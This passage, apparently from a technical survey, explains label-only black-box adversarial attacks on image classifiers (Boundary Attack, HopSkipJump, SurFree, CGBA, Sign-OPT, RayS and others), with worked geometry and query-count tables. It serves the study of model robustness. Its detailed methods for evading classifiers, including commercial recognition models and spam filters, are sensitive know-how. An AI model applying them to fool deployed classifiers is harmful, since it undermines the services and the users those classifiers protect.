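The shortest distance to the boundary in the example is 2.4, so 2.55 is about 6% too long. Further halving won't help, because the exact distance along this line is 2.545. What remains is an error of direction. The line from (3, 2) to (0, 0) is 19.4 degrees away from the shortest route, and for a linear model

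g(v) = 2.4 / cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and the shortest route. At 10 degrees, the distance would be 2.44.

With two inputs, more searches can remove the error altogether. Lowering a alone flips the label at (−1, 2), and lowering b alone flips it at (3, −1). The straight line through these points is the decision boundary, 0.6a + 0.8b = 1, and its nearest point to (3, 2) is (1.56, 0.08), at distance 2.4. Głuch and Urbanke use the same two searches to show how little a linear classifier in the plane hides. The attacker doesn't need the logit at (3, 2) to find the nearest flip, and still can't tell that it is 2.4, because doubling all three parameters would double the logit without changing any label.

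For an image, the main difficulty is searching in the wrong direction. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/388 with the shortest route to the boundary, so a linear boundary would be about 388 times further away in that direction. Running a separate search for each component would correct this, but at ten labels per search it would take about 1.5 million labels. Attackers usually look for a better starting direction first. Liu and colleagues describe the standard first step as trying random noise or other images until one gets a wrong label, then running a binary search along the line between it and the original image.

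### Averaging labels over random noise

The other way to rebuild a graded quantity is to add random noise to an input many times and record how often the classifier returns a given label. Ilyas and colleagues call the result a proxy score. The label itself still changes abruptly at the boundary, but the share of noisy copies on one side of the boundary changes smoothly as the input moves.

Take the point (1, 0.6), which is just inside the positive region of the running example, and add to each component an independent random number between −0.2 and 0.2. With very many copies, the shares would be:

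| Input | Logit (hidden) | Share labelled "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.740 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.02 | 0.563 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.00 | 0.500 |

Lowering a by 0.1 reduces the share by 0.177, and lowering b by the same amount reduces it by 0.240. These two numbers give a direction within half a degree of the true gradient, although the attacker has seen only labels.

The proxy needs many queries. A share estimated from 50 copies has a standard error of about 0.06, and halving that error takes four times as many queries. The proxy is also useless far from the boundary. At (3, 2), every noisy copy would be labeled "positive", so the share would be 1 in all directions. No copy could cross the boundary unless the noise exceeded 1.71 per component. Wider noise reaches further but averages over a larger region, where a curved boundary may change direction.

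Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies of the image and a noise range of only 0.001. Noise this small can work because the attack, like their attack on the top probability, repeatedly pulls the image towards the original picture, which keeps it close to the boundary. If the service returns a ranked list, the attack also scores each copy by the target's position in the list.

### The price of labels in 2018

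The proxy score explains most of the 2.7 million queries that Ilyas and colleagues reported for labels alone. With success rates added, their comparison looks like this:

| What the attacker saw | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Top label and its probability | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Top label alone | 2.7 million | 90% |

The attack in the last row is the attack in the middle row with each probability replaced by a proxy score. Each proxy score is an average that takes 50 labels to compute, and the last row's median is 54 times the middle row's. Nearly all of the extra queries therefore come from approximating scores for a method designed to use them.

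The 2.7 million figure is therefore a historical result for one method on one model, not an estimate of how many labels the task requires. Later methods designed around the decision boundary need far fewer, and Liu and colleagues design their attack for budgets of under 100 queries, though for the easier untargeted task.

### Optimising from comparisons

Once an attacker has measured the distance to the boundary in one direction, a single label can show whether the boundary is nearer in another. In the direction of (0, 0), the distance is 2.545. To test the diagonal, which lowers a and b equally, the attacker moves 2.545 along it from (3, 2) and queries (1.2, 0.2). The label is "negative", so the boundary must be nearer in that direction. A new binary search would put the distance at 2.42.

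The attacker is then minimising a function by asking which of two values is smaller. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied how much this loses compared with seeing the values, when the values are noisy and the comparisons are only probably right. They proved that with T queries in d dimensions, no method that sees the noisy values can guarantee an expected error smaller than a constant times √(d / T). The lower bound has the same form for comparisons that become less reliable as the two values get closer, as happens when comparing two noisy readings. Their algorithm, which uses only comparisons, achieves an error of d · √(d / T), ignoring logarithms. In either setting, reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many queries.

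The algorithm picks one component at random, finds the best value for it with a search much like binary search, and repeats. When a comparison is unreliable, the algorithm runs it again until the answer is very likely to be right. If every comparison is right with some fixed probability above one half, however close the values are, the error shrinks much faster, with a guarantee of the form exp(−c√(T / d)) for some constant c.

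These results support the idea that the order of values gives an optimiser most of the information it needs, which fits the success of random search with scores. They may not carry over to label-only attacks, though, because the proofs assume a strongly convex function, which curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, with a gradient that changes at a limited rate. The distance to a neural network's decision boundary need not have this shape. The equal rates also depend on noise that makes the later digits of the values unreliable. Many classifiers return exactly the same score each time they are given the same input, and Jamieson and colleagues note that without noise, methods that use only values can nearly match those that use gradients. The theorem therefore doesn't show that exact scores are no more useful than labels.

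Jamieson and colleagues left open whether their assumptions were necessary and whether the factor-of-d gap could be closed. Work on such questions continues, for example in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026).

### Classifiers with a convex region

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) worked directly with labels. They assumed a two-class model in which one class occupies a convex region, meaning that the straight segment between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear classifiers fit this description, as do detectors that flag anything outside a sphere of normal behaviour. The attacker knows one input of each class and wants a "negative" input whose distance from the original is at most 1 + ε times the minimum.

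The easiest case is a convex positive region with changes measured by the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. All inputs within an l1 distance C of (3, 2) form a diamond with four corners. For C = 2, the corners are (1, 2), (5, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 4), and all four are "positive". By convexity, so is everything between them, so four labels are enough to prove that no change of 2 or less can flip the decision. For C = 4, the corner (3, −2) is "negative", so the smallest change that flips the decision is between 2 and 4. The next test uses their geometric mean, 2.83, where all the corners are "positive" again, and the search continues in this way, converging on the true minimum of 3.

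A diamond in d dimensions has 2d corners, so L rounds of this search take at most 2dL queries. A refined version reduces the growth from dL to about d√L. Any algorithm needs at least d queries, and at least L, to guarantee success. The attacker never has to map the whole boundary, which can take a number of queries exponential in d for general convex regions. If the negative region is convex instead, Nelson and colleagues have a randomised method whose number of queries grows as d⁵, which is polynomial but comes to roughly 10²⁶ for an image with 150,528 components.

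Switching to the l2 norm changes the picture completely when the positive region is convex. In the worst case, every algorithm needs at least

α^((d−2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

If the attacker must come within a factor of two of the smallest change (ε = 1), then α = 4/3. The bound is then about 1.3 million queries with 100 inputs and about 10⁶² with 1,000 inputs.

The reason is easiest to see when the positive region is a ball around the original input, with one flat slice cut off in an unknown direction. The nearest "negative" input is on the cut. A query outside the missing slice gets the same label as it would for a complete ball, so the attacker has to keep trying directions until a query falls inside the slice. Counting alone gives a minimum of 21 yes-or-no answers to distinguish 1.3 million possible slices. The search takes far more because almost every label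 is predictable and rules out very little.

This lower bound applies to attackers who need a nearly minimal change and face the worst possible convex region. An attacker who accepts a change √d times larger than necessary can still use the 2d corners. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their theory favors the attacker in other respects, because it assumes that the attacker can query any point in the model's input space and that the model stays fixed. A spammer has to send actual emails, may not know which features the filter computes from them, and may see only some of the filter's decisions.

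Trained classifiers don't have to resemble a ball with a hidden slice. If the boundary is nearly flat around the point where a binary search ends, d numbers describe its direction there, and the attacker can't predict how small changes to that point will be labeled.

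## Following the decision boundary with labels alone

Small changes to an input are informative only right beside the decision boundary. Label-only attacks therefore start from an input that already has the wrong label, however different it looks from the original, and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Brendel and colleagues described this as the reverse of essentially all earlier attacks, which start at the original and move away from it until the label changes.

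The reversal also reduces what the attacker needs to learn from the labels. The attacker wants to minimise the distance from the original, and can calculate that distance without a query. Each candidate needs only one query, to check whether it still has the wrong label. Because the attacker has an input with the wrong label from the start and can stop at any time, papers on these attacks mostly report how small the perturbation is after a given number of queries.

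Parts of this approach are older than the study of adversarial examples. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, trace them to research on digital watermarks, invisible marks that a detector recognises in a protected image. A watermark detector is a two-class classifier, so removing the mark with as little damage to the image as possible is the same problem as finding a small perturbation that flips a label. In work dating back to 1997, attackers who could query a detector but not see inside it used binary search to reach the decision boundary and estimated the gradient there.

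### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the first attack of this kind that worked on large neural networks and realistic photographs. An untargeted Boundary Attack starts from random noise, redrawn until the model gives it a wrong label. A targeted one starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a random direction and takes a sideways step, whose length is a fraction δ of the current distance to the original. It adjusts the result so that the distance to the original stays the same.
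2. It queries the new point. If the label is no longer wrong, it discards the step and draws another direction.
3. If the label is still wrong, it moves a small fraction ε of the distance towards the original and queries again. It keeps the new point only if the label is wrong there too.

In the running example, suppose the attack has reached (0.88, 0.58), just on the "negative" side of the boundary and 2.55 from (3, 2). With two inputs, there are only two sideways directions. A step of 0.2 in one of them leads to (0.78, 0.75), where the label is "positive", so the attack rejects it. The same step in the other direction leads to (1.00, 0.42), which is still "negative". An inward step of 0.05 from there reaches (1.04, 0.45), where the label is also "negative" and the distance to (3, 2) has fallen to 2.50. An inward step of 0.1 would have crossed the boundary.

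The example also shows how the attack can tune its step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of all random directions should stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer than half do, the boundary probably curves noticeably within the step, so the attack reduces δ. If about half or more do, it increases δ. It adjusts ε similarly, based on how often the inward steps succeed. Inward steps have less room as the attack approaches a nearest point, and the attack has converged when ε has shrunk almost to zero.

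Brendel and colleagues compared the results with those of attacks that use exact gradients. On a ResNet-50, these were the median squared changes per component over 250 ImageNet photographs:

| Attack | What it uses | Median squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | gradients | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | gradients | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
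| DeepFool | gradients | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The Boundary Attack's typical perturbation was about 15% larger in l2 norm than DeepFool's, and about a third smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which refines a perturbation over thousands of gradient steps. Using only labels, the Boundary Attack therefore found perturbations about as small as those found by attacks with full access to the model.

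The Boundary Attack needed far more computation than the other two attacks. Averaged over 20 images, it made 1.2 million forward passes through the ResNet-50, each of which is a query. DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 of each. At the 2018 price and rate limit used earlier for other attacks, 1.2 million queries for a single image would cost about $2,900 and take 11 hours.

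The attack needed those 1.2 million queries to converge, and most of them made small improvements. In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the image looked clearly like a cat to a person, with no trace of the dog, but the model still labelled it "Dalmatian".

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognised over 500 brands and one that recognised over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top-ranked name. It worked on both models, though they were harder to attack than the research models. For a few images, such as one showing the Shell logo, the perturbation was about as small as on ImageNet. For most, it was 100 to 300 times larger per component, which left slightly noticeable noise in some of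 the pictures.

### HopSkipJump's estimate of the gradient

Liu and colleagues attribute the Boundary Attack's need for many queries to its unguided search. The attack draws each new direction without using the ones that failed. A failed step is still informative, because if moving in direction u from a boundary point restores the correct label, moving in direction −u probably won't. HopSkipJump, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both successful and failed steps to estimate the gradient's direction.

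Each iteration begins with a binary search between the current wrong-label input and the original, which gives a point x very close to the boundary. The attack then queries B points around x, called probes here, and computes

(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Each u_b is a random vector of length 1, and δ is a small distance. The function φ is +1 if the classifier gives the probe the wrong label the attacker wants and −1 if it doesn't, so each vector is counted in the direction that leads to that label.

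For the running example, take the boundary point (0.88, 0.59), with δ = 0.1 and four probes. The attacker wants the label "negative".

| u | Probe | Label | φ · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.98, 0.59) | "positive" | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0.88, 0.69) | "positive" | (0, −1) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.82, 0.67) | "positive" | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | (0.80, 0.53) | "negative" | (−0.8, −0.6) |

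The average of the last column is (−0.3, −0.6). This estimate uses four labels and is about 10 degrees off the direction in which the logit falls fastest, (−0.6, −0.8).

The estimate gives the gradient's direction but not its length. Doubling the model's three parameters would double the gradient but change none of the labels, so the average would be the same. The length of the average depends mainly on the number of inputs and probes. HopSkipJump works without the logit's steepness because it measures distances with binary search.

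Like the proxy score, the estimate works only near the boundary. Further away, all the labels agree and the estimate is just a sum of random vectors. For a large image, x has to be very close to the boundary. Random directions in 150,528 dimensions are almost parallel to the boundary, so a probe at distance δ from x typically moves only about δ/388 towards or away from the boundary. If x is several times further from the boundary than that, hardly any probes will cross.

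For an input with d components, Chen and colleagues accordingly set δ in the l2 version to 1/d of the distance from the original. They continue the binary search until the remaining interval is d^(−3/2) of the length searched, which is smaller than δ by a factor of √d. This takes about 26 queries for an image of this size. The number grows only with the logarithm of d, so the extra precision adds few queries.

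### How much 100 labels reveal

HopSkipJump starts with 100 probes per gradient estimate. On a flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(2B / πd) when the number of probes, B, is much smaller than the number of input components, d. With 100 probes and 150,528 components, the cosine is about 0.02, which puts the estimate nearly 89 degrees from the true gradient.

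This estimate is poor, but it is close to the best possible with 100 labels. The counting bound on finding a direction from yes-or-no answers shows that reaching a cosine of 0.02 takes at least about 47 labels, so the simple average uses only about twice the minimum. It is this efficient because labels beside the boundary are hard to predict, so each one provides almost a full bit of information.

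The gradient direction is easier to estimate for smaller images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components, so an estimate from 100 labels has a cosine of about 0.14 with the true gradient. In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, HopSkipJump reached a median l2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000.

### Correcting for an uneven split

The binary search never ends exactly on the boundary. It stops slightly on the wrong-label side, so more than half of the probes tend to have the wrong label. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average of φ, written φ̄, from each answer:

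(1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b

Suppose 80 of 100 probes have the wrong label. The average φ̄ is then (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. Subtracting it gives each of the 80 wrong labels a weight of 0.4 and each of the 20 correct ones a weight of −1.6. The correct labels count four times as much, which makes sense because they are the ones that help locate the boundary. The random vectors average to zero, so subtracting a constant leaves the expected direction unchanged, but the sum of the squared weights falls from 100 to 64, which reduces the noise. If all 100 probes returned the same label, the corrected estimate would be zero instead of an arbitrary direction.

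Chen and colleagues proved that the correction reduces the variance when the average of φ differs from zero by at least an amount on the order of 1/√B. For B = 100 probes, this means a split more uneven than roughly 55 to 45.

### The step and the return

The attack next moves from x along the estimated direction, deeper into the wrong-label region. In iteration t, the step size is the distance from x to the original, divided by √t. If the label at the new point isn't the one the attacker wants, the attack halves the step until it is. The next iteration begins with a binary search between the new point and the original to find a different point on the boundary.

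In the example, the first step from (0.88, 0.59) has length 2.55 and follows the direction obtained from the four labels. It leads to (−0.26, −1.69), which is "negative". The binary search back towards (3, 2) ends near (1.41, 0.20), at a distance of 2.41 from that point. One iteration has removed most of the excess over the minimum distance of 2.4.

This was partly luck, because the error in the gradient estimate happened to tilt the step in a useful direction. With the exact gradient, the same step would have ended at a distance of 2.44. The exact gradient at the boundary point is apparently not the best direction to move in, and several later attacks improve on this step.

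The number of probes per iteration grows as 100√t, where t is the iteration number, because the estimates need to be more accurate when little improvement remains. These estimates use most of the query budget. For example, 42 iterations use about 18,400 probes, compared with about 1,100 queries for the binary searches.

### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems support the design. One concerns an idealised version of the attack that has exact gradients and a two-class model with a smooth boundary. Let r_t be the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the current boundary point and the line from the original to that point. If r_t is 1, the line meets the boundary at a right angle, and no small move along the boundary shortens it to first order. Chen and colleagues proved that if the step is the current distance times t^(−q), with q between ½ and 1, then

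1 − r_t ≤ c · t^(q−1)

for some constant c. The angle therefore shrinks towards zero, and the attack approaches a stationary point. It may be only a local minimum, with a closer part of the boundary somewhere else.

The other theorem concerns the estimate. If x is exactly on the boundary, the cosine of the angle between the estimate's expected value and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

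Here ∇S is the gradient of the margin S, and L limits how fast that gradient can change from point to point. The bound approaches 1 as δ shrinks, so the estimate has no systematic error in the limit. The factor d² is one reason to make δ proportional to 1/d.

Neither theorem gives the number of queries an attack will take, so the evidence for the full HopSkipJump algorithm comes from experiments. The convergence theorem assumes gradients that a label-only attacker doesn't have, and HopSkipJump's step size corresponds to q = ½, just outside the range the theorem covers. The theorem on the gradient estimate describes an average over infinitely many probes, but after the first 100 probes on a large image, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.02.

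### The distances reached in 2019

Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet photographs. These are the median l2 distances from the original:

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump | untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
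| HopSkipJump | targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Dividing these distances by 388, the square root of the number of components, gives a typical change per colour value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the change from an untargeted HopSkipJump attack was about 6 after 1,000 queries and about 0.5 after 20,000. The change from the Boundary Attack was still about 21 after 5,000 queries. HopSkipJump had a smaller median distance after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack had after 20,000.

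HopSkipJump also has an l-infinity version, which uses only the signs of the estimate. After 1,000 queries, its median l-infinity distance in untargeted attacks was 0.057, compared with 0.262 for the Boundary Attack, which was designed for the l2 norm.

According to Chen and colleagues, an untargeted HopSkipJump attack matched the figure of 0.96 that Carlini and Wagner's attack achieves with gradients, using 10,000 to 15,000 queries. That comparison overstates HopSkipJump's performance, because the 0.96 is for targeted attacks, and targeted HopSkipJump didn't match it within 25,000 queries.

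The figures in the table are historical and depend on the details of the test. In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) ran HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50 with 350 other ImageNet photographs and got untargeted medians of 14.56, 4.01 and 1.85 for the same three budgets, the last more than twice the 2019 figure. A new attack may therefore beat a published number just because it had easier images or a better starting point, so only comparisons within one experiment are reliable.

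### Why targeted attacks cost more

A targeted attack is harder even for an attacker who has the model's weights. On VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, Brendel and colleagues' results imply that targeted perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack were about three times as large as untargeted ones. For the Boundary Attack, the ratio was almost six. Some of the increase comes from the task itself, because the nearest input with the target label can't be closer than the nearest input with any wrong label.

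The rest comes from the shape of the region the attack has to stay in. An untargeted attack on ImageNet can use the regions of all 999 wrong classes, but a targeted attack can use only one. In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) plotted slices through this region for a few images. The region was wide with a nearly flat boundary for untargeted attacks, but narrow with a strongly curved boundary for targeted ones. A long step along the estimated direction can overshoot a narrow region, so HopSkipJump has to halve its step and makes less progress.

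The starting point matters more too. Both attacks move from one wrong-label point to another nearby, so they usually end at the point closest to the original within whichever region they started in. If the running example had a second "negative" region, a disc of radius 0.5 around (3, 4), its nearest point to the original would be (3, 3.5), only 1.5 away. An attack that starts from (0, 0) would still end at (1.56, 0.08), at a distance of 2.4, with no indication that the disc existed.

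Chen and colleagues suggested that this may happen to targeted HopSkipJump, which starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. They left the choice of a better start to future work. The problem may often be mild for untargeted attacks. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different minima at similar distances from the original image.

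Reza and colleagues later tested a simple remedy that earlier attacks had neglected. They tried several images of the target class and started from the one whose direction had the nearest boundary. With one random image, the initial l2 distance was around 85 and finding the boundary took about 20 queries. Trying 50 images reduced the distance by more than 30 for about 110 extra queries. So few are needed because one query at the best distance so far is usually enough to rule out a worse candidate.

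### Planes, tangents and semicircles

Later attacks also follow the boundary but use the estimated direction differently. Most assume that the boundary is nearly flat around the current point.

GeoDA, the attack by Rahmati and colleagues, treats the boundary as a plane. It estimates the plane's normal (the direction at right angles to it) from the labels of random probes, then moves from the original input along that normal until the label changes. In the running example, the exact normal leads to the nearest input with a different label in one iteration. Using the normal estimated from the four labels, the attack would reach a label change at a distance of 2.44.

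This approach is sensitive to errors in the normal, which directly lengthen the path. On a flat boundary, a cosine of 0.02 between the estimated and true normals would make the path 50 times longer than necessary. GeoDA improves its estimates by drawing probes only from smooth, low-frequency patterns, which span far fewer dimensions than all possible images. This reduced the median after 1,000 queries from 11.76 to 8.16. However, Maho and colleagues point out that the best perturbation may lie outside these patterns.

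Rahmati and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed number of queries among the iterations. The best division increases the number of queries by a constant factor at each iteration, about 1.41 with their settings. They proved that the attack converges to the smallest l2 perturbation if the boundary's curvature is small enough, but the proof assumes unlimited queries for each estimate.

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) changed the direction of HopSkipJump's outward step in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*. Their Tangent Attack draws a hemisphere around the current boundary point, on the wrong-label side, and moves to the point where a line from the original just touches the hemisphere. If the boundary is flat, no other point on the hemisphere gives a shorter distance after the return to the boundary. In the running example, with the exact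 normal and a step of 0.5 from (0.88, 0.59), HopSkipJump would reduce the distance from 2.55 to 2.50, and the Tangent Attack to 2.42.

The tangent point in this example is only 0.07 beyond the boundary, so a small bend in the boundary could put the point on the correct-label side. For curved boundaries, Ma and colleagues stretched the hemisphere into half an ellipsoid, which moves the point further out. The gains in their tests were moderate. On the ImageNet model Inception-v3, the mean distance after 10,000 queries fell from 30.4 to 25.6 in targeted attacks and from 7.97 to 7.79 in untargeted ones.

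SurFree uses no queries to estimate the normal to the decision boundary. Maho and colleagues observed that HopSkipJump and its successors make no progress while collecting probes, which produces long plateaus in plots of distance against number of queries. SurFree instead picks a random direction, which defines a plane together with the line from the original to the current point. It then searches that plane along the circle with this line as its diameter. Every other point on the circle is closer to the original than the current point is, so any misclassified point the attack finds there is an improvement.

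If the boundary is a straight line in the plane, the circle crosses it a second time at the point nearest the original, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. SurFree tests a few angles on each side and refines a successful one with a binary search. If every test fails, it drops the direction and draws another.

With 500 queries per image on a ResNet-18, SurFree found adversarial examples within an l2 distance of 10 from the original for 44% of images, compared with 13% for HopSkipJump and 25% for GeoDA. With a limit of 5, SurFree's share was 23%, so Mahmood and Rathbun's statement that it can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer is true only for a generous distance limit.

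CGBA, by Reza and colleagues, searches along a semicircle as SurFree does, but in the plane that contains the estimated normal to the boundary instead of a random direction. An inaccurate estimate does less harm than in GeoDA, because the search never increases the distance from the original. CGBA-H, a variant for highly curved boundaries, finds a point with the target label on the semicircle, then runs a binary search along the straight line from that point to the original.

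Reza and colleagues tested the attacks together on a ResNet-50, with 1,000 images or pairs of images. The median l2 distances were:

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 queries | Untargeted, 20,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 | 7.87 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | – |
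| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | – |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 4.03 |

GeoDA and SurFree have no targeted entries because the comparison used them only for untargeted attacks. Reza and colleagues argue that the results refute the view that estimating the normal wastes queries, and CGBA did beat SurFree at all three budgets.

Better geometry explains only some of the differences in the table. GeoDA, SurFree and both versions of CGBA also restricted their changes to fewer dimensions, an advantage that the original HopSkipJump lacks. In a separate test on 100 images, CGBA's median after 1,000 queries was 5.29 when it used a sixteenth of the frequency components and 10.49 when it used a little over half of them. At small query budgets, the choice of frequency components can therefore matter as much as the path along the boundary. After 10,000 queries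 the difference was smaller, with medians of 0.88 and 1.19.

Researchers disagree about how flat the boundary is in targeted attacks. Ma and colleagues found that their hemisphere did better than the ellipsoid in these attacks, and inferred that the boundary of a single class must be locally smoother. Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary and found the opposite. Direct observation is stronger evidence than an inference from which attack did better, but they plotted only five pairs of images.

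The estimated normal is only approximate, even where the boundary is flat. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025), which builds on CGBA, notes that the estimate may not be perpendicular to the boundary even within the search plane, because the attack uses far fewer probes than the image has dimensions.

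## Searching over directions, and the query counts reached so far

HopSkipJump and its relatives move a point along the decision boundary. A second family of label-only attacks searches over directions instead. The smallest perturbation lies in the direction v with the smallest distance to the boundary, g(v). The attacker can minimise g like any other function, but each evaluation requires querying the classifier.

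### From a binary search to a single label

OPT, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures g(v) with a binary search, turns v slightly and measures again. The difference shows which way g slopes, and the attack moves v downhill. In the running example, the direction from (3, 2) towards (0, 0) is (−0.83, −0.55), and the boundary is 2.545 away. Lowering each component of the direction by 0.1 in turn gives the other two rows:

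| Direction | g | Label at distance 2.545 |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.83, −0.55) | 2.545 | on the boundary |
| (−0.93, −0.55) | 2.595 | "positive" |
| (−0.83, −0.65) | 2.484 | "negative" |

The first change lengthens the distance by 0.050 and the second shortens it by 0.061. Dividing these differences by the change of −0.1 gives a gradient of about (−0.50, 0.61). Subtracting half the gradient from the direction gives (−0.58, −0.86), where the boundary distance is 2.403, compared with the minimum of 2.4.

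Each value of g requires a binary search of ten or more labels. Sign-OPT, a 2020 successor, avoids most of these searches by keeping only the sign of each difference. One label at the known distance of 2.545 is enough to determine that sign. The last column of the table shows the signs, where "negative" means that the boundary is nearer in the changed direction. Adding the two changes, each multiplied by its sign, gives (−1, 1), which is within 6 degrees of OPT's estimate.

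For images, Sign-OPT typically tests 200 random changes before each step, according to Liu and colleagues. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, worked out how good such an estimate is. With q test directions at right angles to one another and d input components, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient averages

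(1/d) · (1 + 2(q − 1)/π)

With 200 labels and 150,528 components, this gives a cosine of about 0.03. HopSkipJump's estimates follow nearly the same rule, as expected, since both attacks collect one-bit answers about random directions near the boundary.

### Adding momentum

Xu and colleagues observed that earlier attacks of this kind concentrated on better gradient estimates and then took ordinary gradient descent steps. Their attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum by keeping a second vector, alongside the current direction, that accumulates past gradient estimates. In each round, the attack estimates the gradient at a point between the two and uses the result to update both.

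An estimate from a few hundred labels captures only a tiny part of the true gradient, so the update of the accumulated vector divides the estimate by the average squared cosine above. With 200 labels and 150,528 components, this multiplies the estimate by about 1,200. Each enlarged estimate is very noisy but correct on average. The current direction moves by the unscaled estimate.

For an idealised version of the attack, Xu and colleagues proved that the excess distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex. That assumption fails even for a linear classifier, because lengthening the vector v doesn't change g, and a convex function with this property has to be constant. The case for momentum therefore rests on experiments. These are mean l2 distances on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, for the convolutional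 network Inception-v4 and the Swin Transformer:

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| CGBA-H | 4.10 | 11.56 | 7.81 | 10.83 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |

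Momentum made untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 slightly worse, but it cut the distance for targeted attacks on Swin by almost two thirds. ARS-OPT-S draws its test directions from a space of only 9,408 dimensions, and this restriction helped more than momentum did in three of the four columns. CGBA-H, the semicircle attack for curved boundaries, also searches a reduced space, so comparing it with ARS-OPT-S is fairer. The two performed almost equally in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, and ARS-OPT-S did much better in the other columns.

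### Flipping signs in blocks

An l-infinity limit allows every component to change by the full amount, and the best perturbation of a linear model does that. RayS, an attack from 2020, therefore considers only directions whose components are all +1 or −1. It starts with +1 everywhere, divides the components into halves and flips the signs in one half at a time, keeping a flip if it shortens the distance to the boundary. It then repeats this with quarters, eighths and so on.

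For example, suppose a linear model has four inputs with weights 2, 1, −4 and 0.5, and the logit of the original input is 6.

| Signs tested | Change in logit per unit moved | Boundary distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | −0.5 | 12 | start |
| − − + + | −6.5 | 0.92 | keep |
| − − − − | +0.5 | none | reject |
| + − + + | −2.5 | 2.40 | reject |
| − + + + | −4.5 | 1.33 | reject |
| − − − + | +1.5 | none | reject |
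| − − + − | −7.5 | 0.80 | keep |

The fast gradient sign method would choose the same final signs if it had access to the weights. No other perturbation with an l-infinity norm of 0.80 or less reaches the boundary. Flipping half of the components at once achieved most of the improvement. Flipping large blocks often works on images too, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

RayS still measures each improved distance with a binary search, which takes about 10 queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *ADBA* that the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better. Suppose the best distance so far is 0.20, and two new candidates have unknown boundary distances of 0.07 and 0.11. Both candidates give a wrong label at 0.20, so the attack tries 0.10, where only the first does. After these four queries, the attack keeps the first candidate and records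 0.10 as its new distance, without locating the boundary at 0.07. If neither candidate had given a wrong label at 0.20, the attack would have dropped both after two queries.

The attack should test the distance most likely to separate the two candidates. If each candidate has probability a of giving a wrong label there, independently of the other, the test separates them with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability reaches its maximum of one half when a is one half, so the best distance to test is the median of the likely boundary distances. The attack then needs two tests on average, or four queries. A version called ADBA-md estimates the median from a curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to measured distances. In their experiments it used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per round, fewer than predicted, partly because the attack can drop a pair after two queries.

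Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries:

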